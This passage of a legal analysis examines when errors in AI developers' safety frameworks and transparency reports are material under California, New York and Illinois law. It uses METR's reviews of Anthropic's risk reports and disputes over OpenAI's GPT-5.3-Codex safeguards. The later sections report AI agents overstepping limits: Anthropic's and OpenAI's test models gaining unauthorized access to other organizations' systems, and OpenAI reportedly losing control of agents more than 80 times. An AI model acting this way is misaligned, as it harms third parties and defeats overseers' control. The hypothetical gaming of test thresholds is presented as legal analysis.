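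An outsider who has read the missing text can help judge whether it is material. METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted information. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where noted. That statement comes close to an independent opinion on whether the redactions are material.

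Anthropic also had its model Claude Mythos 5 review a draft of its August 2026 risk report. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the review criticized the company for redacting an entire incident when it could have published a less specific version. Anthropic published the criticism and called it fair. If a less specific version would have protected the secret, removing the whole incident may not have been "necessary". But the statutory redaction rules apply only to documents that a developer publishes to comply with the law, which may not include every risk report. By publishing the criticism, Anthropic also told readers that something informative was missing.

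### What officials know and the public doesn't

Suppose the company left the laboratory trial out of its public report but described it fully in a confidential filing to California's Office of Emergency Services. The officials would not be misled about the trial, but the filing could not correct the public's impression, because the law bars the public from seeing it. The total mix of information therefore depends on the reader, and a court judging a public report should consider only what the public could have known.

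The confidential filing might even hurt the company. When investors sued General Motors and Cruise over the 2023 accident, the court compared Cruise's public statements with the account Cruise had to give regulators. Pao and colleagues report that the discrepancies were enough to support allegations that the statements were false and that the company had the state of mind required for fraud. An AI developer's filing could similarly prove that the developer knew about the laboratory trial when it published a reassuring report, which would make the good-faith exception harder to use.

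The error could also be in the filing, while the public report is accurate. The developer might then argue that officials can read its website. This argument is fair if the company published a clear account of the trial in the same week, but weaker if the truth was in an old blog post, because officials have little reason to check a formal filing against everything the company has published.

Officials may not have complete information either. Illinois requires developers to show auditors unredacted versions of their published documents, but lets developers redact the audit report before giving it to the state. The public will learn even less from the state's annual reports, which begin in 2029 and will describe critical safety incidents only in anonymized, aggregated form. These descriptions will rarely be specific enough to correct a statement about one company's model.

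### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Outside evaluators can give the public some of the information it lacks. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assessed the danger from misalignment, meaning a model acting on aims its developer did not intend. The company rated the risk of catastrophic harm as low, based on claims about what the models could do covertly, how likely they were to be misaligned, and how far monitoring and other safeguards would limit the harm.

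Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during the publication process.

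They thought the risk was indeed probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They thought the report fell far short of confidently ruling out misalignment. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

These findings do not establish that Anthropic misstated anything. People often change their minds when they see more evidence, and a public report is not misleading just because it omits some of it. But the review helps explain how a court might treat outside evidence.

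Suppose another developer says its model is safe because its monitoring catches nearly every dangerous action, but the monitoring is poor and the model is safe only because it isn't capable enough to do much harm. An informed outsider would consider the error material even though the conclusion was right, because the next model may be more capable, and the same poor monitoring would then matter a great deal.

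A review like METR's could also be evidence that particular facts are important. If withheld examples change an expert's view of a company's monitoring, other informed readers would probably want to know about them too. But whether the company's published text was misleading without them depends on what the text claimed about monitoring.

Since October 20, readers of Anthropic's report have been able to consider METR's opinion, but they still can't see the withheld examples, so they have to decide how much to trust the reviewers.

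An outsider may also accept a company's overall conclusion but question something more specific. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. This is a difference of judgment, but it may matter more than the agreement about overall risk to a reader who wants to know whether a company's warning system works.

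### Corrections after release

Suppose the company adds the laboratory trial to its transparency report three weeks after releasing the model. The correction does not make the original sentence immaterial, because a court should judge that sentence by what readers knew when the company published it.

In a dispute over a shareholder vote, a clear correction before the vote may solve the problem, since shareholders can still vote with accurate information. For a transparency report, the closest equivalent to the vote is the model's release, because SB 53 requires the developer to publish the report by then. If a correction comes three weeks after release, people have already been using the model without the information the law meant the public to have.

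The correction should matter more to the penalty, which depends on the severity of the violation. An error that stood for an hour is less serious than one that stood for a year. The court could also consider whether the company found the error itself and how openly the company corrected it. A prompt correction is some evidence that the company was honest when it made the original statement, though it does not show that the statement was reasonable.

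Courts should be wary if the state argues that correcting a statement shows the company thought the fact important. Careful companies correct trivial errors too, and they would do so less readily if each correction helped prove a violation. California bars evidence of later safety measures when it is offered to prove negligence or other fault. A developer could ask a court to treat corrections the same way, although materiality is not a question of fault.

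Anthropic's August report corrected its February risk report. The Next Web reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, the company's filters for biological-weapons requests did not run on the platforms where contractors gave feedback on its models. About 50,000 people had access and generated roughly 133 million exchanges. Anthropic used a model to search the transcripts, and staff who read a selection of those it flagged found no clearly concerning misuse. The February report had not considered these platforms, and Anthropic changed its assessment of the February risk from "very low" to "low".

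An informed outsider would care about the size of the gap, even though the search results were reassuring. But a risk rating is an opinion, and the correction alone does not show that the rating was unreasonable in February.

A precise statement is more likely to remain true when a company later adds to it. On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth in September. The company had searched about 141,000 transcripts but missed some, which it found while gathering material for METR. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. Finding a fourth incident elsewhere would make the statement "there were three incidents" false, but not "we found three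 incidents in this search".

A correction also has to reach people who read the original. METR (2026) published separate reviews of two versions of an Anthropic risk report in March, with an appendix on how the reviews differed, and did the same for another report in May. A developer that silently replaces its report informs only new readers. If the developer adds the failed laboratory trial and calls the change "minor clarifications", it has made a new misleading statement.

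## Sorting errors in frameworks and transparency reports

A developer that rereads its system card closely will usually find mistakes, such as a number from the wrong row or an outdated committee name. It then has to work out which of them a court would call material. Accountants make similar judgments every year about errors in large companies' accounts, and the SEC has given them guidance.

Under an old rule of thumb, accountants treated an error of less than 5 percent as immaterial. The SEC's *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999) describes a hypothetical company whose errors together overstated its profit by 4 percent. The managers and the auditor concluded that the errors did not matter because no single item was off by more than 5 percent. The SEC staff disagreed, explaining that a company may use 5 percent as a first step in judging which errors are unlikely to be material, but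 that relying on it alone has "no basis in the accounting literature or the law".

According to an SEC press release, the agency's chairman had promised the guidance after a growing number of companies used "immaterial" adjustments to manage their reported earnings. If nobody questions a 4 percent error, a manager can add 4 percent to earnings whenever profits disappoint. The staff thought investors would care about this practice because it would let management adjust every earnings figure within a margin of error.

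### Signs that a small error matters

The staff listed nine circumstances that may make a small error material. The list concerns money, but each item has a rough analogue in a safety document, shown in the right-hand column below. No court is known to have applied the list to AI.

| A small error in a company's accounts may be material if it... | A small error in a safety document may be material if it... |
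|---|---|
| concerns something the company can measure precisely, not an estimate | misreports a count from the test logs, not an expert's estimate |
| masks a change in earnings or another trend | makes a dangerous skill look flat or falling when it is rising |
| hides a failure to meet analysts' expectations | hides that the model crossed a capability threshold |
| changes a loss into a profit, or the reverse | turns a failed test into a pass |
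| concerns a part of the business that management has called important | concerns a safeguard that the developer has called essential |
| affects compliance with regulations | hides that the developer left out something the law requires |
| affects compliance with a loan agreement or other contract | conceals a breach of the safety framework |
| increases managers' pay | lets managers release a model in time to earn a bonus |
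| conceals an unlawful transaction | conceals an incident that the developer had to report to the state |

Whether an error is material depends partly on how precisely the figure can be measured. Accountants can usually work out what a company owes its suppliers more exactly than what it might lose in a lawsuit, so an error that is material in the first figure may be trivial in the second. Suppose a developer's logs record 412 dangerous answers, but the developer reports 380. That 8 percent error may be material because a computer counted the answers. Now suppose the company's biologists estimated that the model would save a weapon-maker 24 percent of the work, but the developer reports 20 percent. That error is about twice as large in proportion, but it may not matter because the biologists could easily have estimated 20 percent themselves.

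The comparison with loan agreements is looser. A borrower that breaks a term of its loan may have to repay the money at once, and it can't rewrite the agreement alone. A developer writes its own framework, can change it, and risks only a capped penalty for breaking it. Still, the framework is the main standard outsiders have for judging the company, so they have good reason to care when an error conceals a breach.

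The SEC staff said that intent does not make an error material, but "may provide significant evidence of materiality", because a manager who changes a figure on purpose presumably expects the change to affect readers. If an executive tells staff to take two points off a bioweapons score, the company will struggle to argue later that the change was insignificant. The inference is weaker if the lie was meant to deceive someone other than the report's readers. For example, if an engineer backdates a test by a day to hide a missed deadline from her boss, that shows only that she expected the date to matter to her boss.

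Federal law also requires public companies to keep books that are accurate in reasonable detail, so a deliberate error in their accounts can be unlawful even if it is immaterial. The three AI laws have no general rule like this. A deliberate but trivial falsehood in a system card does not violate their bans.

The SEC's guidance is of limited help with AI. It records the views of the agency's staff, who wrote it for financial statements and cautioned that other factors may apply in other contexts. They also left open whether something can be material to investors for non-financial reasons, and most of what a safety report covers is non-financial.

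Even the 5 percent first step is hard to apply to safety reports. An accountant can compare an error with the company's profit, but a safety report has no such total. If a developer reports that its safeguards stopped 99 percent of dangerous requests when they stopped 95 percent, it overstates the successes by about 4 percent and understates the failures by 80 percent, so it could choose whichever percentage looked smaller.

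### Eight invented errors

The errors below are in a large developer's framework or transparency report. The answers assume that the court judges importance as an informed outsider would. They address only materiality, so the good-faith exception might still protect the developer.

| Error | What the truth would change for the reader | Material? | Best contrary argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| The report gives the release date as May 12. The model came out on May 2. | Nothing about the danger | No. A release date is not a statement about catastrophic risk. | The safety review ended on May 9, so the false date hides that the company released the model first. |
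| An employee types a bioweapons score of 14 percent as 12. The limit is 50. | Very little, since the model is far below the limit either way | Probably not | The previous model scored 9, so the error shrinks the rise from five points to three. |
| The report describes a filter for biological requests as active. An engineer had switched it off before release. | The model lacked a defense that readers thought it had | Yes | Other safeguards stopped nearly all the same requests. |
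| The report says an outside group "independently tested" the model. The group spent two days reading the company's own results. | Nobody outside the company ran any tests | Probably | The group published a clear account of its work on the same day. |
| The framework requires a test of whether the model can evade monitoring. Staff skipped it, and the report lists it as done. | The evidence does not exist, and the company broke its own rule | Yes | Staff ran a harder test of the same ability, and the model did badly. |
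| The framework describes a six-member review committee. The committee now has five members and a new name. | Who reviews a release, but not whether anyone does | Probably not | The member who left was the only one from outside the company. |
| The model scored 7 percent on a test with a limit of 5. Staff then raised the limit to 8 and reported a pass. | The model failed under the rule that applied when staff ran the test | Yes | The old limit was a mistake, and most experts would have chosen 8. |
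| Five test scores are each one or two points too low. | Little for any one score, but together they hide that the average is over the limit | Probably, if the court considers them together | The laws ban "a" materially false statement, and no single score is important. |

The contrary argument about the release date shows how an administrative detail can become a claim about safety. If the report also lists May 9 as the date the company finished its review, a reader who sees a release date of May 12 will conclude that the review came first. The two dates together then misdescribe how the company managed the risk, and the ban applies.

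Whether the false statement about the skipped test is material may depend on which ban the state relies on. Under the broader ban, on misstating catastrophic risk or its management, the company has a serious defense in having run a harder test. If that test covered everything the required one would have shown, learning of the skipped test might barely change an informed reader's estimate of the danger. Under the narrower ban, on misstating compliance with the framework, the reader wants to know whether the company did what it promised, and it did not. But some promises are more important than others. A false claim that staff ran a required test is much more serious than a false claim that they filed the results within ten days when they took eleven.

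The developer could have avoided misleading readers by adding a sentence to explain that it had replaced the required test with a harder one and why. It would still have broken its framework unless the framework allowed substitutions. The developer should also have disclosed that it raised the limit. "The model passed" is literally true under the new limit, but it leaves out that change, which is the fact readers most need. If the report had included the score, both limits and the date of the change, readers could have decided for themselves whether 8 was reasonable.

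The description of the committee is not material just because it is out of date, but it may point to another violation. If the committee changed two years ago, the company may have missed its yearly review of the framework or done it carelessly.

Once someone notices the mistyped score, the company should correct it, even though the error is probably immaterial, because changing a number on a website costs almost nothing. The SEC staff did not expect companies to correct every insignificant clerical error in their accounts, but they did consider the cost of correction.

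### When small errors add up

For a fuller example of the last error in the table, suppose a developer's framework requires it to hold back any model that averages above 50 on five biology tests.

| Test | True score | Published score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 52 | 50 |
| B | 49 | 48 |
| C | 51 | 49 |
| D | 50 | 49 |
| E | 53 | 51 |
| Average | 51 | 49.4 |

Every error is smaller than 5 percent of the true score. No single error would have brought the average down to 50, so a court that considered them one at a time might dismiss all five, even though together they hide that the developer should not have released the model.

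SEC staff tell companies to decide first whether each error is material by itself. If none is, the company should consider the errors' combined effect on each subtotal and total, and on the accounts as a whole.

The wording of the AI laws makes the second step harder. An auditor gives an opinion on a company's financial statements as a whole, but the bans apply to "a" materially false or misleading statement, so the developer could argue that five immaterial statements do not add up to one material statement. The easiest answer is to find a sentence that depends on all five scores. If the report gives the average as 49.4 or says the model is within the limit, that sentence is false and clearly material. If the report contains only the five scores, the state would have to argue that the list is a single statement about the model's biological risk. That reading is reasonable, since a developer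 publishes such a list to be read as a whole, but a court might not accept it.

The direction of the errors is also evidence of how they arose. If honest typing mistakes were equally likely to raise or lower a score, all five would be too low only about 3 percent of the time. That should make an investigator suspicious, but it does not prove dishonesty, because grading software that ignored unfinished answers could have lowered every score without anyone intending it.

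Errors can also build up from one report to the next. Suppose a developer reports only how much each new model's score has risen since the last one, and rounds every rise of 2.4 points down to 2. After five releases, readers who know that the original model scored 39 will think the latest one scores 49, when it scores 51. Although rounding 2.4 to 2 is normally harmless, the fifth report may be materially misleading if the developer knows that people are adding up the figures and that the true total is now above its limit.

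### When one error cannot cancel another

A company may not excuse a material error by pointing to another error that offsets it. The SEC staff gave the example of a company that overstates its revenue and expenses by the same amount. Its profit is correct, but the accounts are still materially misleading if revenue is important, because investors will think the company sells more than it does.

A safety report could go wrong in the same way. Suppose a developer rates each model's overall danger by averaging its biology and hacking scores. The report gives the biology score as 21 when it was 31, and the hacking score as 30 when it was 20. The two errors cancel out in the average, but a reader concerned about biological weapons still sees a score ten points too low, and a city relying on the scores would prepare for the wrong kind of attack.

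Offsetting errors is fairer when no error matters by itself. If two of five scores are a point too high and two are a point too low, the average is correct and the reader has lost very little. The SEC's staff advise particular care when one of the figures is an estimate. A developer that exaggerated how many requests its filter stopped, which it can count, should not get credit because its experts probably overestimated how many terrorists would try, since nobody can show that the overestimate was large enough to cancel the exaggeration.

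### What Illinois's auditors will look for

A developer's own staff and lawyers now do most of this sorting, but in Illinois outsiders will do it too. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that the state goes further than California and New York by making developers pay for an independent audit every year. The duty starts on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first becomes a large frontier developer, whichever is later.

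The auditor must be demonstrably competent, including having experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer cannot make the fee depend on the result. In the report, the auditor must describe whether the developer "substantially complied" with the law's requirements, explain any "material deviations" and recommend improvements. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls, which are the procedures and people that are supposed to catch mistakes. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and a summary.

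Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audit as covering compliance with the whole act. The text from the Illinois General Assembly limits it to the "requirements of this Section", meaning the section on frameworks, transparency reports and false statements. Incident reporting is in a different section, so an auditor could find substantial compliance at a company that had failed to report a serious incident. But the ban on materially false statements is in the audited section, so auditors will have to assess whether the developer's statements broke it.

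The act does not define "substantially complied" or "material deviations". It requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but AI safety auditors, unlike financial auditors, do not have decades of either to draw on. In July 2025, when California was considering an audit requirement, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted concerns that AI auditing was a new field with too few qualified firms. California's proposal would have delayed audits until 2030 to let the market grow, but the Legislature later dropped them.

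Financial auditors mainly check whether a company's accounts are free of material misstatement. Illinois auditors will also check whether a company did what it was required to do. A misstatement is an error in what a company tells people, while a deviation is a failure to meet a requirement, and a company can have either without the other.

Suppose a developer's framework requires an outside laboratory to test every new model. After a fire at the laboratory, the developer releases its next model without the test. The developer writes in its transparency report, "We did not carry out the outside test that our framework requires." Skipping the test is very probably a material deviation, because the law requires the developer to comply with its framework, but the developer has made no false statement about it.

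Suppose the laboratory runs the test as the framework requires, and a fault in the developer's publishing software changes the result from a fail to a pass. The published result is materially false, but if the developer had checked the software carefully, the good-faith exception may apply. The ban would then not cover the statement, so the auditor might have no deviation from the ban to report. A sensible auditor would still describe the fault when assessing the company's internal controls.

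Poor controls can also be a material deviation before anything goes wrong. A company might hold every safety review its framework requires but, for six months, keep none of the required records. The company could truthfully say it completed every review, but an auditor could still call the missing records a material deviation because nobody could check whether the next such claim was true.

A court deciding whether a statement was material would not have to follow the auditor's conclusion, but would probably want to know it. If the auditor called a skipped test a material deviation, the developer would find it harder to argue that lying about the test was trivial. If the auditor reported no material deviation, that would be weaker evidence that the lie was trivial, because an auditor who samples a few releases may never have seen the test.

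A developer's summary of its audit can also mislead. Suppose the auditor finds that the developer substantially complied but had two material deviations, and the summary mentions only the substantial compliance. That is a half-truth about whether the developer followed the law, and if the deviations were from its framework, the narrower ban applies. Publishing the auditor's full report beside the summary would help, as long as the developer did not redact the deviations.

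### Severity and the penalty

A court that finds a statement material has to consider its importance again when it sets the penalty. California's penalty section makes the amount "dependent upon the severity of the violation", up to the ceiling. Because severity is a matter of degree, while materiality is a yes-or-no question, a developer that loses on materiality can use much of the same evidence to argue for a lower penalty. Running a harder test, as in the earlier example, may not excuse a false claim that staff ran the required one, but it is a good reason to reduce the penalty.

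The penalty section doesn't explain what makes a violation severe. By contrast, another California penalty statute, *Civil Code section 1748.83* (published by California Public Law), requires the court to consider any relevant circumstances that the parties present. An earlier version of SB 53 gives some guidance. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the July 2025 version had three penalty levels, depending on whether the developer knew it was breaking the law and whether it had created a danger.

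| | No danger of death, serious injury or catastrophe | Danger of death, serious injury or catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Developer did not know | Lowest level, with 30 days to fix the problem | Middle level |
| Developer knew | Middle level | Highest level |

The Legislature replaced these levels with the single word "severity". It probably wanted judges to consider the same two questions more flexibly, rather than something else, because knowledge and danger both ordinarily affect how serious a violation is. A judge could use the old levels as a rough guide but would not have to.

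Probably only the danger that the violation created or concealed counts, because every violation would be severe if the general danger of frontier AI counted too.

Severity matters even more for violations that do not have to be material. California penalizes a large developer for failing to publish a compliant document, report an incident or follow its framework, and none of these grounds includes the word "material". In September 2025, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations objected to "a $1 million fine for a possible paperwork error", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. They wanted the state to focus on "material failures" and give companies at least 60 days to fix problems.

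The objection was overstated, because $1 million is the maximum penalty and a paperwork error should draw a much smaller one. But the final penalty section does not require materiality for these grounds or give companies time to correct a violation. If a company commits in its framework to file test results within ten days and takes eleven, it has technically failed to follow the framework. That trivial delay is a violation that deserves little or no penalty, even though a trivial false statement about the delay would not be a violation.

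### One false sentence in three documents

Suppose a developer writes, "Automated monitoring covers every session in which our staff use the model to write code." But the monitoring has never worked on one of the developer's two computing clusters, which handles 40 percent of the sessions. The developer's framework requires it to monitor all of them. The sentence first appears in a transparency report in March. In May, an engineer discovers the problem and tells her manager, who does nothing. The sentence appears again in a revised framework in June and in a confidential summary for state officials in July.

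The sentence is almost certainly material in all three documents, since the company was not monitoring two-fifths of the work in which its model might misbehave. But the good-faith exception could cover the March report if staff reasonably relied on a control panel that wrongly showed the monitoring as active. It is unlikely to cover the later documents, because by then the company knew the panel was wrong.

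If the exception covers none of them, the state still has to show how many violations there were. Other California laws specify how to count. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.4* (California Public Law), which enforces a neighboring law on AI transparency, makes each day of a violation a separate violation. *Civil Code section 1798.503* (California Public Law), which enforces a law on checking users' ages, sets a penalty of up to $2,500 per affected child for a negligent violation and $7,500 for an intentional one. SB 53 has neither kind of rule, which is one more sign that a false sentence does not become a new violation every day it stays online, but this does not settle how to count three documents.

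| What the court counts | Violations | Maximum in California | Maximum in Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| The false claim, however often the company repeats it | 1 | $1 million | $1 million |
| Each audience, meaning the public and state officials | 2 | $2 million | $4 million |
| Each document | 3 | $3 million | $7 million |
| Each document, once under each ban | 6 | $6 million | $16 million |

The Illinois figures assume that the state's law is in force, that the company sent the same summary there, and that the higher maximum applies to every violation after the first. The act does not specify whether a "subsequent violation" is any later violation or only one that follows an earlier penalty. Under the second reading, the Illinois maximums in a first lawsuit would be the same as California's.

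The statute's text best supports counting one violation per document. California penalizes a large developer that "makes a statement" in violation of the bans, and this company made its statement three times, on three dates. The same wording weighs against counting six violations. The sentence may break both bans, because it misdescribes both how the company manages risk and whether it follows its framework, but the company still made only one statement each time. The failure to monitor the second cluster is different conduct and could be a further violation, because it departed from the framework.

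The developer would argue that it committed one violation because it made one mistake, which its lawyers and engineers then copied from one document to the next as a standard sentence, as companies commonly do. It would say that counting every copy punishes a developer for describing its practices consistently. This argument is fairly good for documents published on the same day, but weaker if the company learned between publications that the sentence was wrong and kept copying it.

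Older consumer cases do not help much in counting violations. In a 1973 case about door-to-door encyclopedia sellers, the California Supreme Court counted one violation for each person who heard the false claims, however many claims that person heard. That approach works when the maximum penalty is $2,500 per violation. Under SB 53, it would produce a maximum of $10 billion if 10,000 people read the transparency report. The Legislature can hardly have intended that when it cut the maximum to $1 million per violation.

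From January 2027, three Attorneys General could also sue over the same web page. The penalty sections in California and Illinois do not reduce a state's penalty even if another state has already collected one.

The number of violations affects the total penalty less than it appears to from the table, because the judge can adjust the penalty for severity. A judge who thinks the whole episode deserves $600,000 can impose that amount for one violation or $200,000 for each of three. The number changes the total only if the judge thinks the company should pay more than the maximum for one violation. That could easily happen here, since a manager knew that 40 percent of the sessions were not monitored and the company twice repeated the claim that all of them were.

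## Two disputes over OpenAI's safety statements

Unlike in an invented example, the two sides in a real dispute may disagree about what the company promised, what it did, and even which sentence is supposed to be false. OpenAI has faced two such disputes in 2026. In February a watchdog group accused it of breaking SB 53, and in November California's Attorney General sued it under other laws. No court appears to have ruled on either dispute.

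### GPT-5.3-Codex

On February 5, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that writes software. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), it was the first model the company launched that it treated as having "High" capability in cybersecurity. High is the lower of two danger levels in OpenAI's main safety policy, the Preparedness Framework.

The dispute is about a specific rule for models that OpenAI's own staff use, rather than the general promise in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* to deploy a High model only once its risks are "sufficiently minimized". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an April 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, summarized that rule long before the dispute began. According to the post, High cyber capability "probably" triggers safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment. These safeguards are supposed to stop a model from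 deceiving staff, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before deploying the model. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported the accusation and the company's reply. OpenAI said the group had misread the framework, although it also called the framework's wording "ambiguous". In a note near the end of the system card, it said it had meant to require the safeguards only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that ability.

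The watchdog's best evidence is the same note, in which OpenAI conceded that its wording could give the impression that any internal deployment of a High cyber model needs the safeguards. The Midas Project read the wording that way. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the documents did not look ambiguous to him.

OpenAI's reading also depends on long-range autonomy, an ability for which it acknowledged in the card that it had no "robust evaluations" and relied on substitute tests. *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's announcement of the 2025 version of the policy, listed long-range autonomy as a research category, not as one of the risks the company formally tracked. The Midas Project added that OpenAI's previous, less advanced model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. The card also reports that U.S. government testers saw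 GPT-5.3-Codex still finding new results after tens of hours of analysis. But cybersecurity experts took part in that testing, so it doesn't show how the model would have done alone.

OpenAI's strongest argument is that the rule's safeguards are meant to guard against a model that might copy itself out of the company or sabotage the company's research. A model that loses track of its plan after an hour would struggle to do either, however good it was at hacking. The LessWrong post also helps OpenAI somewhat, because its author was a careful reader with no stake in the dispute and still wrote "probably", though the author's best guess was the watchdog's reading.

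The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would not confirm or deny an investigation. The office does not appear to have taken any public action over GPT-5.3-Codex since.

### A broken promise or a false statement

The simplest charge against OpenAI would be that it failed to follow its framework, since the state would not have to prove materiality. OpenAI came close to conceding part of the facts when it wrote in the card that it monitored its staff's use of the model only afterward. By its own account, such monitoring would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report, the document in which it verifies that its protections work. If the framework required the safeguards, OpenAI would have trouble showing that it had them.

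The state would also have to show that the Preparedness Framework was OpenAI's framework under SB 53. OpenAI also has a *Frontier Governance Framework*, whose definition of severe harm closely follows the state laws' thresholds of 50 deaths or $1 billion. If OpenAI's SB 53 framework in February was a different document that did not include the disputed rule, breaking the rule would not by itself violate the duty to comply with its framework. A false statement about the safeguards could still violate the broader ban, which covers statements made anywhere.

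To prove a false statement, the state would need a particular sentence, not just a broken promise. Three sentences are the most likely candidates.

| What OpenAI said | The objection | OpenAI's likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| It was treating the launch as High, "activating the associated safeguards" | It had not activated all of them | The framework did not require the missing ones, and the card explains why |
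| The model "did not demonstrate" long-range autonomy | It had no robust test for it | It disclosed that it relied on substitute tests and expert judgment |
| It was "confident in our compliance" with SB 53 | It had broken its own framework | This was an honest opinion with a reasonable basis |

The first sentence is the best one to challenge. An outside researcher reading the card's introduction would take "associated safeguards" to mean the ones listed in the published framework, so that phrase can be checked, unlike "strong safeguards." The sentence was false under the watchdog's reading of the framework. If so, the error would also matter, because readers would think OpenAI had protections against a misbehaving model when it mostly had a way of detecting the misbehavior afterwards.

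But the reader could learn this from the same card. The explanation is near the end of a long technical document, but it is in plain language under the heading "Misalignment risks and internal deployment", where a specialist would look. It describes the monitoring and its main weakness, and gives OpenAI's reading of the rule, so a reader would know roughly what protections existed and could compare them with the framework. The card as a whole therefore probably did not mislead an informed outsider about the facts, even if OpenAI was wrong about what its framework required.

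The other two sentences are harder to challenge. "Did not demonstrate" is a weaker claim than "does not have", and the spokesperson named the kinds of evidence behind it. The claim would be misleading if the substitute tests had suggested otherwise, or if the experts had disagreed and OpenAI had left that out. "Confident in our compliance" is a legal opinion, so whether it is misleading depends mainly on whether OpenAI had the basis that readers would expect. The statement would be much harder to defend if OpenAI's lawyers had warned that the watchdog's reading was probably right.

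OpenAI's public statements also differed about the rating itself. Chief executive Sam Altman posted that GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that "hits 'high'" for cybersecurity, as Fortune (2026) reported. In the card, OpenAI wrote that it had no definitive evidence that the model reached that level and was applying the rating as a precaution. Altman's version made the model sound more dangerous, but the difference is probably immaterial because the company gave the model the same rating either way and published its reasons on the day of the release.

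### What ambiguity excuses

If the framework's wording was ambiguous, that would help OpenAI more against a charge of lying than against a charge of failing to comply. The good-faith exception protects a statement based on an honest and reasonable reading of the rule. It would not protect OpenAI if internal emails showed that staff had consistently read the rule as the Midas Project does, then changed their reading when the safeguards weren't ready.

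The exception does not apply to a failure to comply, so a court would have to choose one meaning. Courts often read an unclear contract against the party that wrote it. The Midas Project could ask a court to read OpenAI's framework the same way, since outsiders had no say in its wording. OpenAI would reply that a framework is not a contract and that a company should not pay a penalty for breaking a rule it could not have identified.

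A sensible test is how an informed outsider would have understood the rule before the release. This slightly favors the watchdog, because the best guess in the LessWrong post is a rare example of such a reading. OpenAI's private intent should count for little, because otherwise a company could break a commitment and then say it had meant something narrower.

The card's note might also have changed the rule rather than clarified it. Dropping a required safeguard for a whole class of models would surely be a material modification, which OpenAI would have had to publish and justify within 30 days. OpenAI said it would make the rule's meaning more explicit in "future versions", but the Midas Project argued that it should have fixed any unclear wording before releasing the model. This criticism is fair, since OpenAI wrote the rule and could have edited it. Tyler Johnston, the group's founder,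 said SB 53 requires a company to do little more than adopt a plan of its choice, be honest about it and change it as needed.

OpenAI could also argue that it had promised very little. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) argues that the framework does not commit the company to any particular protective practice. If a court agreed, OpenAI would probably win, but the public would then learn almost nothing from the company's statement that it follows the framework.

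The dispute resumed in July, after OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken into another company's systems. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…*, quoted Johnston as saying that the model responsible "clearly has long-range autonomy". If so, even OpenAI's own reading of the rule now required the safeguards. Several experts also thought the models had reached the higher danger level, "Critical", at which OpenAI had promised to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

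Johnston agreed that a plain reading put the models over that line but conceded that the wording left room for dispute. The Critical threshold refers to exploits "of all severity levels", and it was unclear whether the ones in this incident qualified. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's specific questions about the threshold and said it would publish a technical report after a review. In August, OpenAI announced that an upcoming model, Astra, had hit a critical safety threshold and that it had paused some internal work on the model, according to Fortune (2026). eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that the company was also preparing a new version of the framework.

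These events do not show that OpenAI's statements in February were false, because they concern later models and came months afterwards.

### California's lawsuit

On November 16, 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. The suit followed several incidents in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing got into other organizations' computer systems without permission, including those of the AI company Hugging Face in July.

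Bonta objects to both OpenAI's conduct and its statements. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misleadingly assured its customers and the public that it had "robust monitoring" of its models and tested them in sandboxes (closed-off computer environments) secure enough to keep them from getting out and doing real damage. It also says OpenAI assured the public that its experimental sessions were held under strict control and constant oversight.

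The state alleges instead that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of trouble for weeks and didn't know about the attack on Hugging Face until Hugging Face told it days later. The state also says OpenAI recently admitted to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state has not yet had to prove these allegations.

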